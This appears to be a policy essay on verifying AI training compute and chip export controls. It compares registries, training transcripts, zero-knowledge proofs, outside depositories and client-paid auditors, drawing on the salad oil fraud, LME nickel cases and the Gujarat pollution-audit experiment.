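The developer can't produce a valid proof for a step that takes the total above the limit. The auditor never sees the model's design, although the published hashes reveal how many layers it has.

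Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues estimate that this would add 2% to 10% to the cost of a run like Llama 3.1 405B's, and that a working version could be ready in about 36 months. Nobody has measured the extra cost at full scale. Most of it comes from making the chips give exactly the same result every time, and the figure for that comes from a model with 7 billion weights on eight H100s. The paper also lists thirteen unsolved problems. One is proving the backward part of training at a useful scale, and failure there might require a new design. The estimate is encouraging, but the paper is a research plan and does not yet justify requiring such proofs by law.

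The table compares the four main approaches.

| Approach | Cost | Secrecy | Strength |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low-detail registry of chip use | Very low | High: inspectors see only a list of jobs | Weak: the developer can split or mislabel jobs |
| Full transcripts with partial repeats | Storage for checkpoints that can each take terabytes, plus a trusted cluster | High if the cluster is secure, serious if it leaks | Good against crude lies, uncertain against skilled forgery |
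| Compute accounting | Meters, and another method to check the declared jobs | High for the meters | Can reveal large undeclared runs, but errors may hide a run above the threshold |
| Zero-knowledge proofs | About 1,000 times the original work for fine-tuning; an untested design aims for 2–10% extra | Very high | Very strong for the declared calculation, no evidence about other chips |

A domestic regulator could reasonably start with the low-detail registry and meters, because it can also question staff and demand accounts. A treaty would need transcripts or proofs for the declared runs and compute accounting for everything else, because neither kind of evidence can replace the other.

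### Computing outside the initial run

These methods best suit the initial training run, in which a model learns from a large, fixed collection of data. Developers now do a growing share of training after that run. In reinforcement learning, for example, the model attempts many problems and training strengthens whatever led to good answers. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues say reinforcement learning is increasingly important for the most capable models, but their design doesn't cover it yet. Their design also doesn't cover models that use only some of their weights for each token, as many recent large models do.

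A threshold that counted only the initial run would exclude this work. If a developer uses 8 × 10^24 operations for the initial run and 4 × 10^24 for reinforcement learning, the initial run is below the EU threshold, but the total of 1.2 × 10^25 is above it. Existing law partly covers this. The AI Act counts all computing meant to improve a model before release, including fine-tuning and producing artificial training data, and California counts later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning.

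Checking the total is harder than defining it. In reinforcement learning, the model produces much of its own training data during the run, so the developer can't file a hash of the data beforehand. Inspectors also can't require the data to be in random order, which is one of the better defences against false transcripts. While the model attempts problems, the chips are doing inference, so their power use may look much like that of chips answering customers. Slow links between groups of chips would probably not stop most of this work.

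Developers may also keep improving a model for months, which leaves no obvious date for the second filing. It would make sense to require an update before each release and each time the total training compute grows by a fixed amount, such as 10^25 operations.

Even a correct total would leave out inference, the computing that a finished model uses to answer questions. A model that spends longer on each answer can solve harder problems without further training, so two models with the same registered total may have very different abilities. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* acknowledges that future agreements may have to cover inference. Inspectors would then need to know what the chips do every day, not only during a few large runs, and developers would have to keep records of customers' requests for longer than many customers would like.

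## Outside depositories and their incentives

A developer that keeps its own records can delete any that would incriminate it. The alternative is an outside depository, which keeps records, sealed files or goods for others and vouches for what it holds. Regulators might want one for the chip registry, for sealed records of training runs, and for chips that nobody has installed yet. But a depository can lose or leak what it holds, or vouch for something it doesn't have.

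### Who could be the keeper

| Keeper | What it could gain by hiding, leaking or losing records | What others would fear |
|---|---|---|
| Government | Concealing export approvals that went wrong or, under a treaty, its own undeclared chips | Developers: leaks, and use of the records in unrelated investigations. Rival states: espionage |
| Chip manufacturer | Concealing diversion that could cost it sales; learning what its customers plan to buy | Cloud companies: a supplier that knows exactly what they own. Rival states: orders from the manufacturer's home government |
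| Private firm | Keeping a client, saving on security, selling information | Bribery, hacking and bankruptcy |
| International body | Avoiding a quarrel with a powerful member | Developers: staff who spy for their own governments. States: bias and deadlock |
| Several parties with full copies | Very little from losing or altering one copy, since the others would expose it | A leak from any one of them |

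BIS seems the natural keeper of a registry for export controls, because it has to search the registry anyway, and signed receipts would let outsiders detect any later changes. Nobody needs to read sealed training records unless an inspection takes place, so the developer can keep the encrypted file and give outsiders only its hash. The developer then couldn't alter the file unnoticed. It could still destroy the file, but Baker and colleagues suggest that inspectors could treat a refusal to cooperate as a sign of a violation, as nuclear inspectors do. Chips can't be copied or encrypted, so someone has to guard them in a building.

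### What the AI proposals specify

Most of the registry proposals would have a public body keep the registry, either BIS or an international body, though Sastry and colleagues left the question open. CSET's proposal that a certified third party keep location reports is the clearest case of an outside keeper for American export controls.

Shavit relies on the developer to keep training records, and Baker and colleagues don't name an outside depository either. They suggest that the owners of sensitive data keep it themselves, or that the developer store it encrypted in the owner's country, perhaps for only a few days if nothing looks wrong. Inspectors could also pick hashes at random, and the developer would keep only the data that matches them. Owners of small amounts of data might not have to store any, because a large violation would require an implausible number of them to collude.

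These limits exist to protect secrecy, since the data may include medical files or state secrets. Storage itself would cost little. Baker and colleagues estimate that storing customers' requests for a month would add about 0.01% to the cost of processing them. If the developer keeps the data for a week and an inspector has questions after six months, the hash proves only that some file once existed.

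Uninstalled chips have received less attention. The MIRI draft would gather chips into declared facilities, which differs from handing them to an independent warehouse.

### Why a paid keeper may ask little

The case against letting developers or chip owners hire a private depository has four premises:

1. The depositor chooses the depository.
2. The depositor pays it.
3. Depositors prefer a depository that asks few questions.
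4. Other people bear most of the loss from a false record.

If all four are true, a careful depository has higher costs and fewer clients than a careless one, and the careless one's mistakes mostly hurt strangers. Careless depositories would then take over the market even if nobody paid a bribe.

The third premise is the most doubtful. A smuggler wants a depository that asks no questions, but an honest company might pay extra for a strict one if lenders or regulators trusted its reports more. They would have to be able to tell strict depositories from lax ones before anything goes wrong. The fourth premise depends on the law, and is probably truer of AI than of ordinary commerce. If a warehouse wrongly reports that it still has 1,000 accelerators, and the chips turn up in a foreign military laboratory, the warehouse and the owner may both lose nothing.

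### The salad oil fraud

Allied Crude Vegetable Oil Refining, run by Tony De Angelis, collapsed in November 1963 after borrowing heavily against oil that mostly did not exist. The fraud relied on field warehousing, which Broude (1968) describes in *The Emerging Pattern of Field Warehouse Litigation*. A borrower leased part of its premises to a warehouse company at a nominal rent. The warehouse company fenced off the area and issued receipts for the goods inside, and the borrower gave these receipts to lenders as security. The manager on site officially worked for the warehouse company but was usually the borrower's own stock clerk "on leave".

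Allied leased its tanks to a warehouse company, a subsidiary of American Express. When the company finally examined the tanks, they held mostly "acid soap stock, fish oil and water". It could not say whether the oil had disappeared or had never arrived. It had sent out monthly statements, but an appeal court found that these were apparently just copied from unverified books, so they were no more reliable than the original receipts.

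The case fits the premises well. Allied was a valuable client, and when American Express sold its field warehousing business in May 1963, it kept the Allied account and moved it to a new subsidiary. Lenders and suppliers relied on the receipts. One supplier, Procter & Gamble, stopped making outright sales to Allied in 1962 and began accepting a 20% down payment, with receipts as security for the rest.

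However, the premises don't explain why the lenders failed to protect themselves. They stood to lose a great deal, and by 1963 Allied claimed to have more vegetable oil than the whole country had. Anyone who compared the receipts with national statistics would have seen that something was wrong. A chip regulator could do the same check using the registry's production figures.

Allied could pump the same oil from tank to tank and have inspectors count it twice. This would be harder with chips, because a modern accelerator has its own key, which would identify it as the same chip in both places. But the warehouse would have to unpack the chip and switch it on to check.

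Digital files are easy to identify by their hashes, but a thief can copy a file without removing it, so a depository could pass every inventory count after a leak. A false record might also go undetected for longer than Allied's did, because Allied's creditors eventually asked for their oil, while nobody may ever ask to open a particular training record.

### Stones in place of nickel

The London Metal Exchange (LME) licenses private warehouses to store metal. Traders buy and sell warrants, documents that give ownership of a particular lot. In March 2023 the exchange cancelled nine nickel warrants (*Invalidation of Nine Nickel Warrants and Asian Hours Nickel Trading Postponement*, 2023), which made up 0.14% of its live nickel stock. The warrants were supposed to cover 54 tonnes of nickel, worth about $1.3 million, but the bags held stones, according to *LME rocked by new nickel scandal after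 finding bags of stones*. The warehouse firm Access World confirmed that the bags had been in its Rotterdam warehouse (Desai 2023, *Nickel that failed LME standards was found in Access World warehouses*).

The exchange said compulsory weighing on arrival would identify such bags. But Mining Weekly's *LME to require warehouses to feel their nickel bags after heist* explains that warehouses typically weighed nickel only on arrival, so they would not notice a later swap. The bags had been on warrant since early 2022, according to Fastmarkets' *Access World and the non-nickel stones*. They were discovered more than a year later, after somebody took delivery of nickel from the warehouse.

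The Access World case is weaker evidence of a conflict of interest than the salad oil case. Glencore, a large metals trader, then owned Access World, which is an uncomfortable arrangement for an independent custodian, but Access World itself blamed theft. An honest custodian that checks goods only on arrival could have made the same mistake.

The exchange then asked all its warehouses to inspect every bag of nickel on warrant. In *Completion of Nickel Warrant Checks and Confirmation of Asian Hours Nickel Trading* (2023), it reported that they had found no more false nickel. The warehouses had reason to hope for that result, so it was important that the exchange's own inspectors also tested samples.

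The exchange's *Disciplinary Action* (2026) records a £250,000 penalty for another warehouse firm, Pac Global Services Spain. During a visit to Rotterdam in January 2023, the exchange discovered that the metal behind three nickel warrants had gone to an unapproved building, though the exchange's records still listed it. The firm had the same agent run and inspect the warehouse, and nobody kept written records of the inspections. An outside auditor seems to have done its job by reporting damaged bags, but its client could ignore the report, and the firm replaced the bags only after the exchange found out.

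Chips would tempt a thief more than nickel does. At about $31,000 each, roughly 40 H100s can be bought for $1.3 million, and they fit in five servers and a single van. But chips soon become outdated, unlike nickel, which can stay useful in a warehouse for years. An honest owner would rarely leave thousands of chips in storage for a year, so a long stay would be a reason to inspect.

### Trade repositories

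The closest comparison for a chip registry is a trade repository, a company that keeps records of derivatives for regulators. A derivative is a contract whose value depends on something else, such as an interest rate. Since February 2014, European Union law has required both parties to a derivative to report it to a trade repository. The European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA) supervises the repositories. ESMA's *Thematic Report On fees charged by Credit Rating Agencies and Trade Repositories* (2018) describes them as for-profit companies that charge the reporting firms, which can choose among them, so the first two premises hold for trade repositories.

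There is little direct evidence for the third. ESMA reported that, besides fees, firms considered whether the other party used the same repository, the repository's size, the markets it covered and the cost of connecting to it. Leniency was not among the reported reasons, but firms would be unlikely to admit to it.

The repositories have still made serious mistakes:

- DTCC's repository had to pay €408,000 for giving asset managers data they weren't entitled to, altering the substance of some reports and failing to give regulators proper access, according to ESMA's *DTCC Derivatives Repository fined €408,000 for EMIR data breaches* (2021).
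- ESMA (2021) fined UnaVista €238,500 for similar failures of accuracy and access.
- REGIS-TR paid €186,000 after ESMA (2022) found that it had failed to protect the integrity of its data. It then received a record fine of €1,374,000 from ESMA (2026), partly for failing to keep data confidential and prevent its misuse.

ESMA mostly blamed negligence, and nothing suggests that clients wanted these errors. More likely, the problem is that clients have little reason to pay for accuracy and security that mainly benefit regulators. A chip registry run by a private firm could have the same problem even if no smuggler corrupted it.

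Requiring a report from each party has been useful because it exposes disagreements. In early 2021 about 47% of open derivatives, some 20 million, had no matching report from the other party, according to A-Team Insight. ESMA's *2025 Report on Quality and Use of Data webinar* (2026) shows that the number of unmatched reports has since fallen significantly, so persistent supervision seems to help. The check is weaker when the same firm writes both reports. In 2016 about 600,000 firms reported to repositories, but only 4,705 had their own contracts with one. The others relied on another firm to report for them, which could be the bank on the other side of the deal.

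Like a derivatives trade, a chip sale has two parties, but a smuggler can control both. A training run has only one party, so there would be no second report to check its records against. Regulators also have many chances to notice errors in derivatives data because they use it all the time, and they would have fewer with sealed files.

### Counts, penalties and fees

The simplest remedy is to separate custody from verification. The depository should not employ the depositor's staff or choose its own inspectors, and inspectors should report directly to the regulator. This would have addressed the main weakness at Allied's tanks and two of the failings at Pac Global Services.

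Surprise counts at all of an owner's sites at once work well against large frauds but are poor at finding small ones. In the nickel case, if inspectors had opened the lots behind 300 of the LME's 6,337 live warrants, chosen at random, they would have had about a 35% chance of finding at least one of the nine bad lots. They would have needed to open about 1,800 for a 95% chance.

Liability gives the depository its own reason to check. In the salad oil litigation, receipt holders only had to show that they had asked for their oil and not received it. The warehouse company then had to explain what had happened to the oil, and it lost the case because it couldn't. The same rule would be good for chips, because the depository has the best evidence. New York also made it a misdemeanour to issue a receipt knowing that the goods had not arrived (Justia, *Issue of warehouse receipt for goods not received*,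 2014), but the offence does not cover a warehouse that never checked.

Liability is only as good as the depository's ability to pay. Suppose carelessness earns it a profit *g*, the chance of discovery is *p*, and it would actually pay a penalty *L*. Carelessness is unprofitable only if:

*p* × *L* > *g*

If a lax contract is worth $2 million and the chance of discovery is 10%, the penalty must exceed $20 million to deter it. The American Express subsidiary with the Allied account had about $130,000 in assets and faced claims of $210 million. American Express eventually offered claimants $60 million, but a small independent firm would have had no parent company to do so. A regulator could therefore require each depository to post a large bond in advance. The penalty should go to the regulator, because there may be no lender or other customer with a financial loss to claim.

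Regulating fees is harder. European law requires repositories to publish their fees and relate them to costs, but lets them set the amounts. ESMA found in 2018 that repositories calculated their overall costs rather than the cost of each service, and it still called for better cost records in its follow-up, *further action needed on fees for credit ratings and Trade Repository services*. Even a perfect fee rule would stop only overcharging, and a client could still leave a strict repository for a lax one. To remove the first two premises, the regulator would have to assign each depositor to a depository and pay the depository from a common fund. The depository would depend on the regulator instead, which is acceptable for export controls but less so in a treaty, where the regulator may be one of the parties under suspicion.

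### Splitting custody

Giving several keepers a full copy of a file protects it against loss but makes a leak more likely. Encrypting the file and splitting the key can reduce both risks. Al Ramiah and colleagues suggest that releasing a trained model could require several parties to decrypt it together, and the same method would work for sealed training records. The developer encrypts the file, stores copies of the encrypted version in several places and divides the key into five shares. Any three shares recover the key, but two reveal nothing about it.

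Suppose that each keeper has a 5% chance of leaking what it holds and a 5% chance of losing it, independently of the others, and that the encrypted file itself survives.

| Arrangement | Chance of a leak | Chance of loss |
|---|---|---|
| One keeper with the file | 5% | 5% |
| Five keepers with full copies | 23% | 0.00003% |
| Five keepers with shares, any three needed | 0.12% | 0.12% |

These figures would be far too optimistic if the keepers all used the same faulty software or if three of them answered to the same government. A treaty might give two shares to the United States, two to China and one to a neutral country. Neither rival could open a record alone, but either could with the neutral country's help. A developer would probably also want a veto, but that would let it block an inspection. For a warehouse of chips, the nearest equivalent is a door with two locks and a different government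 holding each key.

### Proving that a file still exists

A depository may be tempted to delete large files to save space. As *Multi-prover Proof-of-Retrievability* (2016) notes, there is a good chance that nobody will ever ask for the data. Asking the depository for a file's hash would not catch this, because it could keep the hash and delete the file. Asking for the whole file would be slow and would reveal its contents.

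Cryptographers have developed a better check called provable data possession, which *Keyword-Based Delegable Proofs of Storage* (2017) credits to Ateniese and colleagues.

1. The owner divides the file into blocks, uses a secret key to compute a short tag for each, and deposits the blocks and tags together.
2. Later, the checker names some blocks at random.
3. The depository calculates a proof from those blocks and their tags. In some versions this is a single short number, however many blocks the checker named.
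4. The checker verifies the proof without receiving the blocks.

If the depository has deleted 1% of the blocks, checking 459 gives a 99% chance of detecting the deletion. But if it has deleted one block in a million, the same check has less than a 0.05% chance, and a deleted block could contain the evidence an inspector needs.

Juels and Kaliski's proof of retrievability solves this by first adding redundant blocks. If any 90% of the blocks are enough to rebuild the file, the stored version is about 11% larger. The depository would then have to delete more than 10% of the blocks to destroy any information, and checking only 44 would reveal the deletion with 99% probability. *Cloud Data Auditing Using Proofs of Retrievability* (2017) describes versions that anyone can check, including some in which the checker learns nothing about the file. *Merkle-Tree-Based Verifiable Public Data Auditing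 for Cloud Object Storage Using Smart Contracts* (2026) summarises other versions that check several copies of a file or spread it over several providers.

These methods were designed for an honest owner who distrusts a storage company. In AI regulation, the owner is the developer that inspectors distrust, and it may also be storing the file. A developer that knew the secret key could make valid tags for a different file, so inspectors would have to create the tags on a computer that both sides trust.

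A successful check also doesn't show that the file is still secret, that anyone still has the key to decrypt it, or that it was ever a true record. A developer could deposit a terabyte of random numbers and pass every check for 20 years. To prevent this, someone has to compare the file with the training run before the developer seals it, and the developer may be paying that person as well.

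## Auditors chosen and paid by the party they audit

Under the January 2026 rule of the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) on sales to China, the exporter already chooses and pays the laboratory that tests its AI chips. The rule bars the laboratory from having any stake in the export except its fee. In explaining the rule, BIS calls the results credible because laboratories must be "free from any ties to manufacturers or suppliers". But the fee is a tie, and possibly a strong one if a laboratory has few other clients. That could be the case, since BIS expected only about 100 more licence applications a year, and the two chips it gives as examples come from Nvidia and AMD.

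### Four sources of bias

An auditor can favour a client without taking a bribe. Four features of the arrangement make this more likely:

- The client selects the auditor. It can look for a lenient one, so auditors have a reason to become known for leniency.
- The client pays. It can offer too little for proper testing or, unless the contract forbids it, withhold the fee after a bad report.
- Repeat business depends on the result. An auditor that reports a problem may lose the client.
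- Nobody rechecks the work. A false report then carries little risk.

A client could have the power to choose its auditor without the power to replace it. If a company had to keep the auditor it chose for a fixed ten-year term, it could pick a lenient firm but could not threaten to replace it.

As with a careless depository, honesty pays only if the expected penalty exceeds the gain from cheating. For an auditor, the gain has three parts: the money *s* it saves by skipping the work, the fee *f* that the client could withhold after a bad report, and the future profit *r* that a bad report would cost. If *c* is the chance of discovery and *L* is the penalty, the condition is:

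*c* × *L* > *s* + *f* + *r*

The lost profit *r* includes profit from this client, who may not come back, and from other clients, who may avoid an auditor known to be strict. Suppose that a laboratory receives its fee in advance, so *f* is zero, and that *s* is $100,000 and *r* is $1 million. The penalty must then exceed $22 million if the chance of detection is 5%, or $5.5 million if it is 20%. If a regulator also assigned laboratories at random, *r* would fall to zero, and with a 20% chance of detection any penalty above $500,000 would be enough.

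The BIS test has all four sources of bias, since the exporter can also switch laboratories between shipments and the rule doesn't provide for routine retests. The rule also doesn't expressly forbid a fee that depends on the chips passing. Rules about fees don't address gifts, such as the entertainment an auditor reportedly accepted in the dummy-server case.

### The Gujarat experiment

The best evidence on whether this arrangement corrupts results comes from pollution audits in the Indian state of Gujarat. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues worked with the state's pollution regulator for two years to change how auditors were chosen, paid and checked (*Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, 2013).

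Since 1996, Gujarat has required plants with high pollution potential to submit a yearly audit. The plant hires and pays a private firm, which visits three times a year, measures pollutants in the wastewater and chimney gases, and sends its report to the plant and the regulator. The system had several safeguards on paper. Audit teams needed a new certificate every two years, a firm could audit the same plant for at most three years in a row, and the regulator could disqualify a firm for inaccurate reports.

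Hardly anyone believed the reports. The regulator thought them useless for enforcement and gave them only a cursory review. Industry representatives went to court to abolish the audits, arguing that the regulator didn't follow them up. Prices also suggested that auditors were skipping the work. A proper audit of a typical textile plant cost about 40,000 rupees (roughly $800), but plants reported paying an average of 24,000, and people in the business said a report could cost as little as 10,000.

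The experiment covered 473 plants around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat. The researchers randomly chose 233 of them for a reformed audit, and the other 240 continued to hire their own auditors. The reform had four parts:

1. The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to use it.
2. A central fund paid the auditor a flat fee of 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the measurements and leave a modest profit.
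3. Engineering colleges repeated a random 20% of the auditor's readings, without warning and usually within a couple of weeks. These colleges never audited plants of this type themselves, so they were not competing for the work.
4. In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the repeat readings. The least accurate quarter of auditors received 35,000 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the most accurate half 52,500, which kept the average at 45,000.

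Late in the second year, the colleges also made surprise visits to plants with ordinary audits. Duflo and colleagues compared the two sets of readings and found that 29% of the ordinary audits falsely reported a reading as within the legal limit. Many of the reported figures were just below the limit, where they would attract less suspicion than very low ones.

The reform cut false reports of compliance by 23 percentage points, or about 80%. Ordinary auditors' readings were too low by an average of 0.30 standard deviations (a measure of how widely the readings varied). Auditors under the reform gave readings 0.15 to 0.21 standard deviations higher, which would close 50% to 70% of that gap.

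These differences do not appear to come from honest firms joining the scheme and dishonest ones staying out. Nine audit firms in the first year and 15 in the second worked under both systems at once. The results held when the researchers compared each firm's audits under one system with its audits under the other, so the same firm was more truthful when the plant had not hired it.

Pollution also fell. About six months after the last audits, a separate survey that didn't rely on the auditors' reports found that pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower at plants with reformed audits than at the others. The dirtiest plants made most of the reductions, probably because the regulator reserved its harshest penalties, such as cutting off a plant's electricity, for readings far above the limit. If the regulator had ignored honest reports, pollution would presumably have fallen much less.

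The experiment had some weaknesses. About 30% of plants in each group filed no audit report in a given year, though the researchers used several methods to check that this had not distorted the results. Plants knew in advance when the auditors were coming and could run their filters harder that day. The researchers assigned the auditors and raised the money themselves. A government office under pressure from local industry might have done both less fairly.

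### Why nobody knows which change did the work

Every plant in the reformed group received the same package, so the experiment can't separate the effects of the package's four parts. Random assignment alone might have produced most of the improvement, or the rechecks might have, or neither might have achieved much without the other. Testing every combination of the parts would have meant splitting the plants into up to 16 groups of only about 30, probably too few to detect any but very large effects.

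Duflo and colleagues expected the parts to depend on each other. If nobody rechecked the readings, a plant could still bribe a better-paid auditor. Rechecks would be less effective if plants still chose their auditors, because auditors could still win work by being known as lenient. Random assignment would not help much if the fee was too low to pay for the measurements. In the formula above, raising the chance of detection from 5% to 20% cuts the necessary penalty to a quarter, random assignment cuts it to an eleventh, and the two together cut it to a forty-fourth.

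There is some evidence about individual parts. Accuracy pay appears to have improved reporting further in the second year, but this comes from comparing the years, not from random assignment, so something else may have changed. Higher pay is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because the average fee rose by 21,000 rupees while doing the work properly cost an auditor about 26,000 more than skipping it. Many honest auditors would therefore have earned less than they had when they skipped measurements.

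In the ordinary audits, auditors could work with the same plant for only three years and risked disqualification, but 29% of the audits still contained a false report of compliance. BIS's power to disqualify a laboratory is a similar threat, and it also needs to be backed by retests.

Retests should work even better for chips than for pollution, because a chip's memory and theoretical speed don't change from day to day as a factory's emissions do. Two competent laboratories should therefore agree, and an auditor couldn't blame a discrepancy on the weather or the production schedule. But half of the repeat visits in Gujarat took place more than ten days after the audit, and by then a shipment of chips could be in China. The second laboratory would have to test the chips before they left, or the first would have to keep some back.

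If BIS had 20% of shipments retested, a laboratory that passed one bad shipment would have a 20% chance of facing a retest. After ten bad shipments, the chance of at least one retest would be 89%. This would make falsifying certificates a poor long-term business, but it would not stop someone who needed only one false certificate.

The chip market also has far fewer clients than Gujarat's audit market did. In Gujarat, dozens of audit firms served hundreds of plants, so losing one client mattered little. A laboratory that tests H200s may depend on one exporter for nearly all of this work, so it probably feels more pressure to please that exporter.

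### Ratings that the borrower pays for

A well-known laboratory has a name to protect, so credit rating agencies may be a better comparison for it than the small, cheap audit firms in Gujarat. A credit rating is an opinion of how likely a borrower is to repay its debts. Investors rely on the rating, but the borrower, known as the issuer of the bonds, commonly chooses the agency and pays for the rating.

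Duflo and colleagues describe a 2011 study in which Strobl and Xia compared the ratings that two agencies gave to the same companies. Issuers paid one agency and investors paid the other. The ratings differed more when the issuer-paid agency seemed to have more business at stake. Different methods could explain a constant difference, but they less easily explain one that varies with the money involved. However, companies that bring in more business may also be larger or harder to rate, so this is weaker evidence than a randomised experiment.

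In the other study, Griffin and Tang examined a single agency's ratings of collateralised debt obligations, investments backed by a bundle of loans. The team that monitored existing ratings made more accurate judgements than the more business-oriented team that issued them, and the gap between the two teams' judgements predicted later downgrades. If these findings are right, some of the agency's staff could see the risk, but theirs was not the judgement that reached investors. A laboratory could likewise have excellent engineers and still issue a misleading certificate.

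Reforms in finance have mostly let clients keep choosing and paying the firms that assess them. In 2008 New York's attorney general got the credit rating agencies to agree to be paid in advance, which stops an issuer from withholding the fee after a bad rating but not from going elsewhere next time. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 put the auditors of public companies under a new oversight body. Three former heads of the Securities and Exchange Commission also argued for compulsory rotation of auditors, but Congress didn't adopt it. As of 2013, Duflo and colleagues knew of no reform anywhere that had fundamentally changed the incentives of third-party auditors.

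### The case for letting clients choose and pay

Defenders of the arrangement can point to industries in which most people accept private audits. A client that wants to convince a bank or an insurer has little use for an audit firm known for false reports. A large firm has many clients, so it would be foolish to risk its reputation for one of them. The firm may also have to pay damages to anyone who loses money by relying on a false report.

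Reputation disciplines an auditor only if the people who choose it have a reason to want a strict one. Investors can refuse to buy shares in a company with an obscure auditor, so the company has a reason to hire a respected one. In Gujarat, plant owners chose the auditors and wanted lenient ones. The H200 rule is closer to the Gujarat system, because the exporter needs a certificate that BIS will accept and gains nothing from using a stricter laboratory. BIS could change this by publishing how each laboratory performs in retests. Liability is also weaker for chips than for company accounts, because a diverted shipment may leave no private victim to sue, as with false warehouse reports.

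A better argument for private auditors is that governments often can't do the audits themselves. Gujarat's High Court introduced private audits because inspections by the regulator, which was responsible for about 20,000 plants, seemed to be failing. BIS has the same problem on a global scale.

Expertise is scarce too. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) estimates that only a few hundred people work full-time on outside safety evaluation of the most advanced AI. METR, one of the best-known non-profit evaluators, had roughly 21 to 50 staff, and Apollo Research, another, had roughly 15 to 20. The British government's AI Security Institute had more than 100 technical staff and £66 million a year, but most governments have nothing comparable. Charging AI companies for audits is the easiest way to pay for more auditors, since the companies have the money and a reason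 to want the audits finished quickly.

This is a good reason to have private auditors, but not to let the client pick them. Everyone who measured pollution in the Gujarat experiment worked for a private firm or a college. The government could have left all the technical work to them and decided only who audited which plant.

Payment by someone else also brings its own bias:

- A regulator may want to avoid embarrassment or please its political superiors. The head of BIS reportedly pressed his staff to approve H200 exports faster, and a laboratory that BIS paid might have felt the same pressure.
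- An insurer wants an accurate picture of the losses it covers, but it probably wouldn't cover the harm from chips that reach a foreign army. It may also want to sell policies to the company under audit.
- A charity may favour auditors who share its views on how dangerous AI is.
- An industry fund may come under the control of its largest contributors.

These biases may be easier to manage than the client's, because they don't all favour a pass. A regulator would also have less reason than an exporter to care about the result of any particular test. Under a treaty, though, the regulator might care a great deal, because it could be the government under suspicion.

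### What Illinois requires

Illinois's SB 315, which the governor signed in July 2026, has the most detailed independence rules for AI auditors in American law. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), neither California nor New York requires independent audits. Illinois's audit requirement starts on 1 January 2028, or 90 days after a company first qualifies as a large developer, whichever is later. The law covers developers with annual revenue above $500 million that train models using more than 10^26 operations.

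Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, as the bill read before it was signed, the developer hires an auditor every year. Neither may have a financial interest in the other, and the developer may not make the auditor's fee depend on the result. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* describes the same two restrictions in the signed law. They are slightly stronger than the BIS rule, which restricts only the laboratory's stake.

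The auditor must have experience working with experts in the safety of advanced models. It has a right to see everything reasonably necessary, including unredacted versions of the developer's published documents, but the developer can require auditors to read these on its premises and take no copies. The auditor's report must describe any serious breach, name the people who did the work, disclose their conflicts of interest and explain the methods.

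The developer then has 30 days to publish the report, after redacting trade secrets and sensitive security information, and to send the redacted copy to the state. Under the Illinois General Assembly's text, officials who ask for more still receive a version with permitted redactions. This is a weakness similar to BIS receiving laboratory certificates through the exporter. The developer must at least describe and justify its redactions, and must keep the full report for as long as the model is in use plus five years.

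Illinois has therefore dealt with fees that depend on the result, but not with who selects the auditor or whether the auditor keeps the client. A developer that dislikes this year's report can lawfully hire a different auditor next year. The text does not limit how long an auditor may serve, and no second auditor repeats any of the work.

The audit covers the developer's safety procedures, including how it protects unreleased model weights from theft. It does not cover chips, and the law doesn't require the auditor to check how many operations a training run used, although that number determines whether the law applies.

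### What the White House accord promises

The September 2026 accord is much vaguer. Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and xAI (part of SpaceX) signed it. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes four layers of control. The company monitors its models, an internal team checks the monitoring, an independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls work, and an independent board committee receives all the reports. President Trump called the accord morally binding, but it creates no legal duties.

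On 3 December the companies agreed to hire their auditors by the end of the month, according to *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, a Reuters story in The Jerusalem Post. They also promised to have minimum internal standards in place by 31 January 2027 and to aim for a first board review by then. Stan (2026) notes in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

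This sequence gives the companies a lot of influence, because each will hire its auditor a month before the deadline for the standards that the auditor is supposed to check. A company could choose an undemanding firm and then settle the standards with it. Companies will also have only four weeks to compare auditors, so they may well turn to firms they already know.

Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, criticises the accord for not defining who qualifies as an auditor, what independence means or how to handle conflicts of interest. Two companies could both keep the accord's promise with audits of very different quality, and a firm could help to design a company's safety controls and then assess them. Desai runs a firm that sells AI audits and would probably benefit from stricter qualifications, but the accord does leave these points out. webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding"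 accord on super intelligence* (2026), which follows the accord's wording closely, mentions the auditor's independence without defining it.

The accord covers AI models but not hardware, even though Nvidia signed it and Nvidia's greatest influence on AI comes from its chips. An auditor could find Nvidia fully compliant with the accord without learning where any of its chips had gone.

### Proposals for auditing AI developers

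Brundage and colleagues propose a much fuller system for the companies that develop the most advanced AI. Auditors would have to disclose their financial relationships, contracts would use standard terms to stop companies from shopping for a favourable auditor, and people would have to wait before moving between an AI company and an audit firm. They also recommend a non-profit "auditor of auditors", modelled on the body that Sarbanes-Oxley created for financial auditors. It could withdraw an auditor's accreditation, and the government would have the final say over its standards.

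The paper lists several alternatives to having the client pay the auditor, including fees from insurers, a pool run by a regulator, payments from business customers and a levy on the whole industry. It recommends none of them because there is little evidence on how well they work. This caution is reasonable, though the Gujarat experiment is good evidence that a central fund can work alongside rechecks and random assignment.

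Brundage and colleagues also point out that an outside evaluator may soften its criticism even if a charity pays all its costs, because it depends on the developer for access to the next model. Evaluators now usually work under confidential contracts that each negotiates separately with the developer, and they often have only days or weeks to do the work. A pooled fee would not end evaluators' dependence on developers, so the law would have to guarantee access, as Illinois does for its audits. A laboratory that tests H200s has less to fear because it can obtain the same chip elsewhere, but an inspector in a data centre depends on the owner for access, much as an evaluator depends on the developer.

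The paper grades audits by four assurance levels. The first is the best of current practice. The second, a near-term goal for the leading companies, involves more access to private information and less reliance on the company's own statements. The third and fourth are not yet feasible, but at the fourth, auditors could rule out serious deception by the company. A similar scale would be useful for hardware. An auditor who only read a company's inventory list would rank near the bottom, and one who opened servers at random and obtained an attestation from each chip would rank much higher.

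Many of the paper's contributors work for organisations that evaluate AI or sell related services, so they have an interest in more auditing. But their proposals would make it harder for careless auditors to operate.

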